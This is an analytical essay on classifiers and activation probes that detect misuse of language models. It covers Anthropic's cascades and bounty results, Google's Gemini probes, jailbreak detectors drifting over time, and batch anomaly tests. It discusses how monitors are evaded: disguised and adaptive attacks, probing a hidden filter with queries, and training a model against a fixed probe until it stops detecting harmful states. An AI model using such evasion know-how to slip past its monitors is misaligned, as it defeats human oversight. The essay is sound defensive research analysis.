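Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They average the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. In training, they then weight each position t in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ, which controls how sharply the weights differ, is 1. If the averages at three positions are −3, −3 and 2, the third receives 98.7% of the weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless without a penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. Averaging over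 a short window and stopping at the first high value also combines two rules that researchers who study hostile discussions treat as alternatives.

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two fine-tuned classifiers, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers cut the test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for very long inputs, where Google found that probes for Gemini were vulnerable.

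In the final system, the probe scores everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For an escalated exchange, the score is

z = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score).

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 0.65. This is one of the easiest combining rules to read, but it explains almost nothing, because a reviewer can see that the probe was responsible for a flag but not what the probe detected.

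### What paid attackers found

Cunningham and colleagues tested all four designs in a bounty program. Participants had to find one method that extracted detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, its answers scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. The "old design" in the table is the researchers' rebuilt version of the 2025 system, and the extra computation needed to run it is set to 100.

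| Design | Relative cost | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that worked on all eight questions | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

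Attackers found less than half as many vulnerabilities per query in the exchange classifier as in the old design. The four complete jailbreaks of the old design took an average of 27 hours, according to the attackers, and the only complete jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

These counts are so small that if the two designs were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in a quarter of such comparisons. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a gap that favorable to them less than 5% of the time. Both calculations treat every query as an independent attempt, so they overstate the evidence if one person's discoveries build on each other.

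The table is not enough to rank the newer designs, because one vulnerability in 198,000 queries and five in 569,000 are consistent with the same underlying rate, and because Anthropic changed the program before testing the last two designs. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, and paid more for complete jailbreaks. The final system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

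The counts of zero also depend on who was testing. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't say whether similarly skilled testers later broke the final system. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government testers got past early classifiers and developed a universal jailbreak, and that its response went beyond patching that one weakness. A bounty program with no successful entries is therefore weak evidence that a well-funded group would fail.

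Two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied also made the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who gets past the monitor this way receives worse help, but the gap between the two attacks suggests other attacks may reduce accuracy less.

The fall in refusals is smaller than the paper's headline comparison implies. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025, but the earlier figure was an increase in the refusal rate and came from different classifiers. Their own version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones, so its main advantage over them is that it uses less compute.

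The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the system scored live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It counts all flags, including correct ones, so the false positive rate can't be much higher. Precision can't be calculated from published data. At this rate the system would flag 500 out of a million queries, and either 50 or 450 of those could be real attempts to get help with weapons.

### What Anthropic uses now

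Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a system like the last one above, but for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cyber activity. A trained LLM classifier's verdict is then combined with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic says it modeled the approach on the constitutional classifiers. For chemical and biological weapons, the system card's summary of protections mentions only "real-time classifier guards", without specifying whether these guards have the same two stages.

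Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November. Summaries published by Anthropic (2026) in October also list automated filters against help with chemical and biological weapons for two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards that also restrict some legitimate biology research.

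When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, most interfaces now have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it instead of refusing it. A false alarm therefore disrupts the user less, which lets Anthropic accept more false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, which still block some harmless work.

The company has moved that margin in both directions during 2026. A jailbreak of its models prompted US export controls, and when the models returned on July 1, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier will block new ones. In August, the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives,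 while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The size of the cut implies that Anthropic considered most of the earlier blocks unnecessary. It also means that the 0.05% from Sonnet 4.5 can't be assumed to hold for later models with different rules.

Outside testers also attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it obtained one with the help of a second, weaker model. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tried to extract information on 200 harmful or dual-use topics and got useful answers on two, both dual-use. These efforts were short compared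 with the 1,736 hours spent on the earlier system. Anthropic calls a jailbreak extremely difficult but not impossible.

### Should a monitor's rules be public?

People who want to evade a monitor can learn what to avoid from a published, readable rule. This is the usual argument for keeping a monitor secret or making it opaque. Rudin doubts that secrecy helps much, and research on strategic classification offers a way to work out when she is right.

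Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, treat the problem as a game. The designer publishes a rule f, and each person then decides whether to change their features from x to x′ before the rule applies. In a simple version, f(x′) is 1 if the rule lets the person through and 0 if it doesn't, getting through is worth v, and the change costs c(x, x′). The person picks the x′ that maximizes

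v·f(x′) − c(x, x′).

They will therefore cheat whenever the cheapest sufficient change costs less than v, and a good designer sets the rule with this in mind.

Suppose a monitor lets through messages with a courtesy score of at least 5. A misuser's messages naturally score 2. Getting through is worth 1 to the misuser, and each extra point of courtesy reduces that gain by 0.1. Reaching 5 still leaves a gain of 0.7, so the misuser does it. To stop them, the designer would have to raise the cutoff above 12, which would also block most honest users. If each extra point reduced the gain by 0.6 instead, adding two or more points would leave the misuser worse off, so the cutoff of 5 would stop them even though everyone knew it.

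Most of the hand-crafted features in the earlier cases are easy to fake in this sense, since anyone can add a greeting or a hedge. An attacker has less freedom to change the content of the reply, because the forbidden information is what the attacker wants. Even if developers announce that a monitor looks for detailed instructions on purifying a restricted chemical, the attacker still can't leave the instructions out. The attacker can disguise them, but the fall in GPQA scores shows that some disguises make the model's answers less accurate. This is probably why Anthropic can publish an example constitution without giving much away. Its entries name the harmful goals, which an attacker already knows.

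Secrecy also fails when evaders can test the monitor. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies an attacker who doesn't know a spam filter's weights but can submit messages and see which ones it blocks. Lowd and Meek showed that, for linear filters, the attacker needs only a manageable number of queries to find a way past the filter that changes the message little more than necessary. Hiding the rule can also hurt the designer. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines people who have to guess a hidden rule from examples. A rule designed for people who respond to it correctly can make more errors when they guess wrong, partly because deserving people then miss a cutoff they could have met.

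These models describe people who change a known set of features, where the difficulty of changing each one is also known. Someone attacking a chat system can invent a disguise that nobody has listed, so although the theory implies that features that are hard to change stay useful after they are published, it can't identify those features in advance. Identifying them requires testing with attackers who can adapt.

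Anthropic's practice lies between the two positions. It has published the method, a constitution and the weights in the final formula, but Sharma, Tong and colleagues omit certain details for security. Participants in the bounty programs could learn from each refusal and try again, so the results show how well the classifiers resist attackers who can test them repeatedly but can't inspect them. Testers found about one serious vulnerability per 53,000 queries in the old design, and testing on that scale gives a company time to notice an account and act. The results don't show what would happen if an attacker obtained the classifiers and could test them in private.

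A fair test of the disclosure argument would have the same adaptive attackers try to evade a hand-crafted monitor and a learned one. All four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested are learned. Nobody tried to evade the politeness features, the 2-Sigma traits or Ozmen and Majumdar's path measures by watching what they flagged and adapting. It is unclear whether anyone has made the comparison elsewhere, so the claim that opaque monitors are harder to evade is plausible but unproven, as is Rudin's reply. The test should set both monitors to the same false positive rate, give half of the attackers the readable rule, and measure how long each monitor takes to repair. The readable monitor should be faster to repair.

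### What an outsider can check

Anyone can read the constitution in the 2025 paper, and a chemist could object to a particular entry without knowing anything about machine learning. The cyber safeguards have similarly definite boundaries. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to work without the source. An outsider can dispute that policy or test it by sending both requests it allows and requests it forbids.

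Error rates and attack results are also public, in more detail than for most commercial monitors, but they come mainly from Anthropic, which chose the traffic, the questions and the threshold for a serious vulnerability. Outside testers provide some independence, but they work under contract and Anthropic reports their findings. A regulator could reasonably ask for the missing figures, especially the share of flags that are correct.

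No one can check the reason for an individual refusal. A toxicologist whose question triggers the classifier can compare it with the published categories and argue that it should be allowed. Anthropic's staff can agree and add similar examples to the training data, but they can't identify the word or rule that caused the flag. An instructor using 2-Sigma's monitor, by contrast, could point to a low score for relevance. The toxicologist may find out what made the difference by rewording the question and sending it again, but an attacker would use the same method.

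Published results also can't show whether the classifier was running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a risk report Anthropic released in August 2026. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover those chats. Testing the public product could not have revealed this, and the public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it.

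## Google's activation probes for Gemini

Anthropic's latest published design uses a probe to screen every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Google has published more about how well different kinds of probe work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The input can be a single request or a conversation of several turns, but these probes don't check Gemini's replies. Harmful requests about cyberattacks are hard to detect because they closely resemble ordinary questions from programmers and security staff.

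### From internal states to one score

For each token in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its internal state. Kramár and colleagues took these states from a layer halfway through Gemini.

The simplest probe has one weight for each number in the state. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to score the token, then averages the scores of all n tokens:

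f = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the state at token j and w is the list of weights. The monitor flags the input if f, plus a fixed offset, passes a threshold. If states had only three numbers and the weights were 2, −1 and 0.5, a token with state (1, 0, 2) would score 2 − 0 + 1 = 3, and one with state (0, 3, 2) would score 0 − 3 + 1 = −2. An input made of these two tokens would score 0.5.

Real states have thousands of numbers, and Lipton notes that a person can't work through a linear model with so many inputs. The numbers also have no names, and the weights are somewhat arbitrary. Rotating all the states and the weights in the same way could change every weight without changing any score.

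Researchers therefore have to find out what a probe detects by testing it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a computer process and killing a person. On held-out types of prompt from the same collection, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. On prompts from another source, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's to 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless. They had apparently learned to detect partly harm and partly alarming wording.

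### A short request in a very long input

Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, enough for several codebases. Kramár and colleagues trained nearly all their probes on short inputs, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They tested the probes on long inputs, some of which contained a harmful request among large amounts of harmless code.

Averaging works badly here. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4, every other token scores −1, and the monitor flags any input scoring above 0. The table shows the results of three rules for combining the token scores. The weighted average gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of a harmless one.

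| Rule | Request alone | Within 1,000 tokens | Within 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Weighted average | 4 | 3.20 | −0.97 |
| Highest single token | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The weighted average resembles an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. It works for an input of 1,000 tokens, but in the longest input the many harmless tokens together outweigh the request. Taking the highest token score avoids this problem, but a single odd token scoring 3 would be enough to flag a harmless input.

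The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests averages token scores within ten-token windows and keeps the highest average. A window containing one odd token would average (3 − 9)/10 = −0.6, while a window inside the harmful request would still average 4. Another new design, MultiMax, applies several learned scoring rules to every token and adds up the highest score from each rule. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at one similar to MultiMax.

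All of these designs first pass each state through a small neural network, so they are even harder to interpret than a linear probe. But if a probe keeps the highest-scoring window, a reviewer could start reading at the passage that produced the score. That passage may not fully explain the score, because the state at each token also reflects the text before it.

### Error rates before and after

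The table compares the main designs. "Disguised attacks" are requests that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrote to get past a monitor. The last column is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Weighted error |
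|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
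| Best AlphaEvolve probe | 4.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 2.04% |

Replacing the plain average with short windows nearly eliminated the problem with long inputs. The selected probe also missed only 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 70.5% for the linear probe. Catching attacks is easy if false alarms don't matter. The linear probe with a moving average missed few attacks of any kind, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

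Some of these test sets are small. Judging by the percentages, there were only 61 harmless security conversations, so the selected probe's 11.5% is seven conversations. The differences between the best probes could also be due to chance. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. When they simulated repeating this process, the selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve probe about half the time.

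Changing the probe's architecture helped less with multi-turn attacks. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of them, possibly because only 41 of its 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks. The change hardly helped with disguised attacks, which the selected probe missed nearly as often as the simple linear probe did.

The test of disguised attacks was also milder than the paper's label for it, "adaptive," suggests. In the final version, the attacker wrote one disguise for each request and got no feedback. Kramár and colleagues had first let the attacker learn from up to ten attempts, and found this worked no better than the same number of independent first attempts. A person could make repeated attempts, so the 42.5% doesn't measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Anthropic's bounty programs, in which people spent thousands of hours adapting to the classifiers,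 are a better guide to that.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that a good architecture also needs varied training data. Adding long inputs to the attention probe's training data cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1%. The new designs came close to that result without training on long inputs, so a better architecture can sometimes replace long training inputs. None of the designs did this for multi-turn attacks without flagging many more harmless inputs. More multi-turn examples would probably help, but 41 are too few to show how much.

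### Adding an LLM judge

Even the selected probe would mostly produce false alarms if used alone. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and caught 91.4% of short attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of the probe's flags would be correct.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with an LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a written prompt). The system passes an input if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. The judge decides only the cases in between. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the second stage contributes to every decision to flag an input.

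The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the judge. Combining them gave a lower error than either alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to Flash. The error was lowest when 8% of inputs went to the judge, according to the main results, or about 3%, according to an appendix. The researchers caution that most of the confidence intervals overlap. They also chose the thresholds for this comparison using the test data, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is.

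### General models against specialized detectors

Flash had the lowest weighted error in the table, although it is a general model that nobody trained for this task. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which reports a benchmark from early 2025, found a much larger advantage for general models. Researchers at CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, asked models such as Claude 3.5 and Grok 2 to classify prompts as harmful or benign, and compared them with commercial and open-source products built to detect misuse. Two of the products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, detected none of the plainly worded requests in some of the most dangerous categories. Some products did detect harmful requests hidden in a known jailbreak, but they also flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe put in the same jailbreak.

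The CeSIA researchers take this as evidence that detecting misuse requires a general understanding of language. But some of the products were designed to detect jailbreaks, so they weren't meant to catch harmful requests in plain wording. The benchmark's overall score also leaves out borderline requests and harmless ones written as jailbreaks, the cases most likely to cause false alarms. And the researchers tested only a handful of products.

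Later tests are more favorable to specialized detectors. Zscaler's network beat a prompted Claude Opus 4.7 at detecting jailbreaks. In Google's tests, the selected probe had a lower weighted error than the small general model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which missed 55% of the long attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04%, compared with 2.50% for one version of the window-based probe, although Kramár and colleagues write that this version outperformed all the language models. The order depends on the weights given to different errors. When they reduced the weight on missed attacks to a fifth and reset the thresholds, the selected probe's error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%, but the probe missed 70% of the disguised attacks at those thresholds.

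General models therefore seem to have an advantage mainly over products trained for some other task. A detector trained on the right kind of attack can match them at far lower cost. But Flash missed half as many disguised attacks as the selected probe, which suggests that general ability still helps when an attack differs from the training data. A safety team can also revise a judge's plain-language instructions, but this may not help much. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts, and none reduced both kinds of error.

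### What Google deployed

Google has put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this work. They don't report which design Google chose, what happens after a flag, or how often the deployed probes are wrong. Google's *Gemini 3.5* announcement mentions interpretability tools that check the model's "inner reasoning before it provides a response". These tools may be probes, but the announcement doesn't use the word. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) model card reports stronger safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and weapons but doesn't describe a monitor or its error rates.

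Outsiders can check part of the method because Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets about subjects such as ethics and news, using the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. The best designs in these tests had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression. The more complex designs mattered less when the training and test data came from the same source. A regulator who wanted to know how well the deployed probes perform would have to ask Google for test results on real traffic.

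### When the model underneath changes

A probe's weights apply to the internal states of one model, and those states change when Google updates the model. Google published its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in May and the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash two months later, so the question of whether a probe still works comes up often.

In the workshop paper *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) warn that even a tiny change can ruin a safety classifier. They used small Qwen models to turn each of 10,000 news comments into a list of about 900 or 1,000 numbers, and trained a logistic regression to recognize toxic comments from these lists. When they added random noise to the numbers without changing the classifier, its AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. But its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors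 with a confidence above 0.8. A company that monitored only the confidence scores could easily miss such a failure.

However, the noise turned the list by about 31°, not the roughly 1° they describe. They added noise of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60, while the original list has a length of 1. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the original list, so the angle between the old and new lists is about arctan(0.60).

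Real updates also affect the scores differently from random noise. If an update changes a state from x to x + e, the probe's score changes by w·e. Random noise produces a different e for each text, which scrambles the ranking. A real update changes the same model for every text, so many of the changes may be similar. For example, if a harmful text scores 1, a harmless one scores −1, and an update adds 1.5 to both, the scores become 2.5 and 0.5. The ranking and the AUROC are unchanged, but a monitor with a threshold of 0 now flags both texts.

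Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their noise. They also report that performance collapsed to near chance when they added the same small vector to every text. This is hard to explain, because by their formula the vector should have shifted all the scores by nearly the same amount and left the ranking almost unchanged.

Tsatsos tested actual updates by training probes on four open-weight models and applying them, unchanged, to versions that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. This training rotated the states for individual prompts by roughly 16° to 38°, about as far as Sahoo and colleagues' noise did, but the probes' AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042. Much of the movement was apparently in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

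The thresholds transferred less well. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the probes flagged rose from 29–42% to 38–68%. A company that checked only the AUROC after an update could therefore miss a large increase in false alarms. The tests used single prompts and models much smaller than Gemini, so Google's probes might transfer better or worse.

Probes might be easier to move between models if they used a different kind of input. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) replaces the raw state with its angles to the states for several hundred fixed example texts. Every model can process the same examples, so a probe trained on one model also works on another without new labels. On one collection of harmful and harmless exchanges, AUROC was 94.9% on the original model and 86.4% after the move. These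 probes also lost less accuracy than standard ones when a model was updated. They are slightly more interpretable because each input corresponds to a text that a person can read, although nobody can say why the model treats two texts as similar.

Updates that train the chat model to produce replies the probe scores as harmless do reliably cause problems. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that if the probe stays fixed during this training, the model's internal states for harmful replies can move to the harmless side of the probe's threshold, so the probe no longer detects them. Probes that the researchers kept refitting turned by up to about 90° from their original direction. A company that trains against a probe should therefore not rely on the original version to monitor the resulting model.

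## A jailbreak detector followed over ten months of user traffic

A monitor can also become outdated while the chat model stays the same, because people keep inventing and sharing new jailbreaks. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, an opaque detector, on the first month of data to classify single prompts. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

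The harmless prompts are real user messages from WildChat, the collection that Sheta and colleagues also used. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated, although Piet and colleagues describe the data as real user interactions. The researchers took 76 jailbreak templates from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on templates. For each day they drew ten, favoring either the templates with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and added a harmful request to each. The other 900 or so jailbreaks came from an existing collection of forum posts. Its labels were so unreliable that the researchers relabelled it by hand and kept only about a third of the prompts.

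The percentages are sensitive to individual templates because there are so few. Each appears about 40 times on average, so one or two new ones that the detector missed could account for much of the rise to 5.5%.

### Training on its own labels

Having people label every week's prompts would keep a detector current but would be very expensive. Piet and colleagues instead tried self-training, in which people label only the first month's prompts. Each week after that, the current detector labels the new prompts, and the researchers add them to the training data as if every label were correct. They then train the next week's detector on everything collected so far.

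At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught in this and other versions of the experiment.

| Detector and first labelled data | False positive rate | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, one month | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
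| Llama 3.2, one month | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2, one week | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2, one week | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, one month | 1% | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 with only a final layer trained, one month | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Self-training worked because jailbreaks changed gradually. If a new jailbreak mixes familiar phrases with unfamiliar ones, the detector can still label it correctly, and the next version learns the unfamiliar phrases too. But a jailbreak that the detector misses enters the training data as a harmless prompt, which may reinforce the error in the next version. In two rows of the table, self-training did slightly worse than leaving the detector unchanged. Retraining on human labels worked well in those cases, so the problem was probably the detector's own labels rather than the retraining.

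This feedback could also be worse in practice than on the benchmark. Jailbreaks make up 17% of the benchmark's prompts, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would add only about 20 harmless prompts to the training data as jailbreaks, alongside nearly 3,900 real ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a detector with the same error rates would label 999 harmless prompts in a million as jailbreaks, along with 997 real ones, so about half of its new jailbreak examples would be wrong. A company could use a stricter threshold for labelling than for flagging, but the detector would then learn from fewer new jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector, so they did not test whether someone could deliberately feed it misleading examples.

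### Testing whether a template works on other requests

A detector that learns from its own labels is unlikely to catch a jailbreak unlike any in its training data. Piet and colleagues tested theirs on two automated attack methods absent from the data. Of the attacks that had produced harmful replies, it caught 10% of those from one method and 14% of those from the other.

The second method, active monitoring, tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a moderation tool labels a reply harmful, a language model splits the user's prompt into a reusable template and a specific request. The monitor then inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time and each about a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small chat model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt.

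Counting kinds of harm helps separate jailbreaks from other harmful exchanges. A long request for a violent story might produce ten violent stories whatever request the monitor inserts, but these count as only one kind of harm. A reviewer can also check the count by reading the extracted template and the ten replies, although the moderation tool that classifies the replies is opaque.

Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the unfamiliar attacks that had produced harmful replies. On the main dataset it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 81.5% of all attempts. Piet and colleagues suggest using it alongside the self-trained detector to alert analysts to new kinds of jailbreak.

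The researchers excluded multi-turn jailbreaks, so these results don't measure how monitors of long conversations age. The 5.5% is also not an estimate for current traffic, because the newest prompt dates from 2023. Active monitoring would be hard to extend to long conversations, because an attack that builds up over ten ordinary messages may have no template to extract. Self-training could in principle use whole conversations, but its success would depend on how quickly multi-turn attacks change, and we can't infer that from 76 templates shared on a website.

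### What an audit needs when the monitor keeps changing

Weekly retraining over nine months produces about 39 detectors. Suppose a user appeals against a flag from July, when the detector gave a prompt a score of 0.62 and the threshold was 0.60. If December's detector gives the same prompt 0.40, that doesn't show whether the company followed its own rule in July. A reviewer would need the detector and threshold in use on the day of the flag. To find out whether the flag resulted from a wrong label in May, they would also need the training data and a record of which labels came from people and which from earlier detectors. Keeping the training data means keeping users' prompts, which may conflict with a company's privacy commitments.

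If the monitor reads another model's internal states, the record should also include that model's version. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining such classifiers with every model update, which would add more versions to record.

Retraining also makes trends hard to interpret. If the number of flags doubles between March and September, jailbreaks may have become more common, or the detector may have become better at finding them. Running the March detector on both months rules out the second explanation, but that detector will miss some of the newer jailbreaks and so may understate the increase.

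A fixed set of named features makes such comparisons easier. The politeness features of Zhang and colleagues match the same grammatical patterns every month, so a change in the counts reflects a change in what people wrote. This advantage weakens if an LLM supplies the feature values and the company later replaces that LLM.

A fixed list of traits can also miss a new kind of misuse. The four traits on 2-Sigma did not cover polite requests for the diagnosis, so the trait scores might have barely moved even if such requests had tripled. A team can add a feature later and calculate it for earlier months, but only if someone notices the gap and the team has kept the conversations.

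### Comparing a whole batch with normal traffic

One way to notice is to test whether a batch of prompts, taken together, differs from normal traffic, which statisticians call a two-sample test. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, applies such a test to a chat model's internal states. The test needs a reference collection without attacks, but no examples of attacks. It is meant to supplement monitors that judge one exchange at a time, which attackers can evade by repeatedly revising their prompts. It outputs a score for how unusual the batch is and features that show where in the internal states the difference lies.

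Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, set out the mathematics of a similar test, SparKer, which they designed for rare anomalies in scientific and other data. SparKer learns a function f(x), the logarithm of how much more common inputs like x are in the batch than in the reference. Where the two are equally common, f is 0. The function is a combination of a few bell-shaped bumps, which move during training toward regions where the batch and the reference differ. The statistic is

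t = 2 [ Σ f(x) over the batch − w Σ (e^f(x) − 1) over the reference ],

where w adjusts for the different sizes of the two collections. Training looks for the f that makes t as large as possible.

Suppose a batch of 10,000 prompts contains 10 attacks, all in a region where the reference predicts one harmless prompt. With that harmless prompt, the region holds 11. If f equals c there and 0 everywhere else, t is 2[11c − (e^c − 1)]. Its maximum is about 33, at e^c = 11. If the region had held only the harmless prompt, the maximum would have been 0.

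A test that compared averages would miss these attacks. Even if 10 attacks in a batch of 10,000 prompts lay three standard deviations from the average harmless prompt, they would move the batch's average by only 0.003 standard deviations, and chance typically moves it by about 0.01. SparKer does better because it looks at small regions, so its advantage would shrink if the attacks were scattered over many of them.

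Grosso and colleagues control false alarms by running the whole procedure, including the search for f, on many batches drawn from the attack-free reference. The p-value is the share of those batches with a larger statistic than the batch under test. A team that raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 1% will get a false alarm from about 1% of normal batches, or about seven a month if it tests one batch an hour. Chance clusters make attacks harder to detect but don't raise this rate, because they also occur in the reference batches. The rate holds only if harmless traffic still resembles the reference, so a surge of students before an exam could set off a false alarm. Any attacks hidden in the reference would also count as normal.

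The ICML test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests on a dataset of jailbreaks for Llama 3. That comparison alone doesn't show how rare attacks can be before the test misses them. In their experiment most similar to chat monitoring, Grosso and colleagues mixed AI-generated lines into samples of 1,000 lines associated with Dante's *Divine Comedy*. The added lines made up 2% to 20% of each sample, whereas attacks on a chat service may be well below 1% of traffic.

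An alarm about a batch also doesn't identify which prompts caused it. In the example above, one of the 11 prompts in the suspicious region is probably harmless, and the test can't determine which. If the region held 20 prompts when the reference predicted 10, about half would be harmless.

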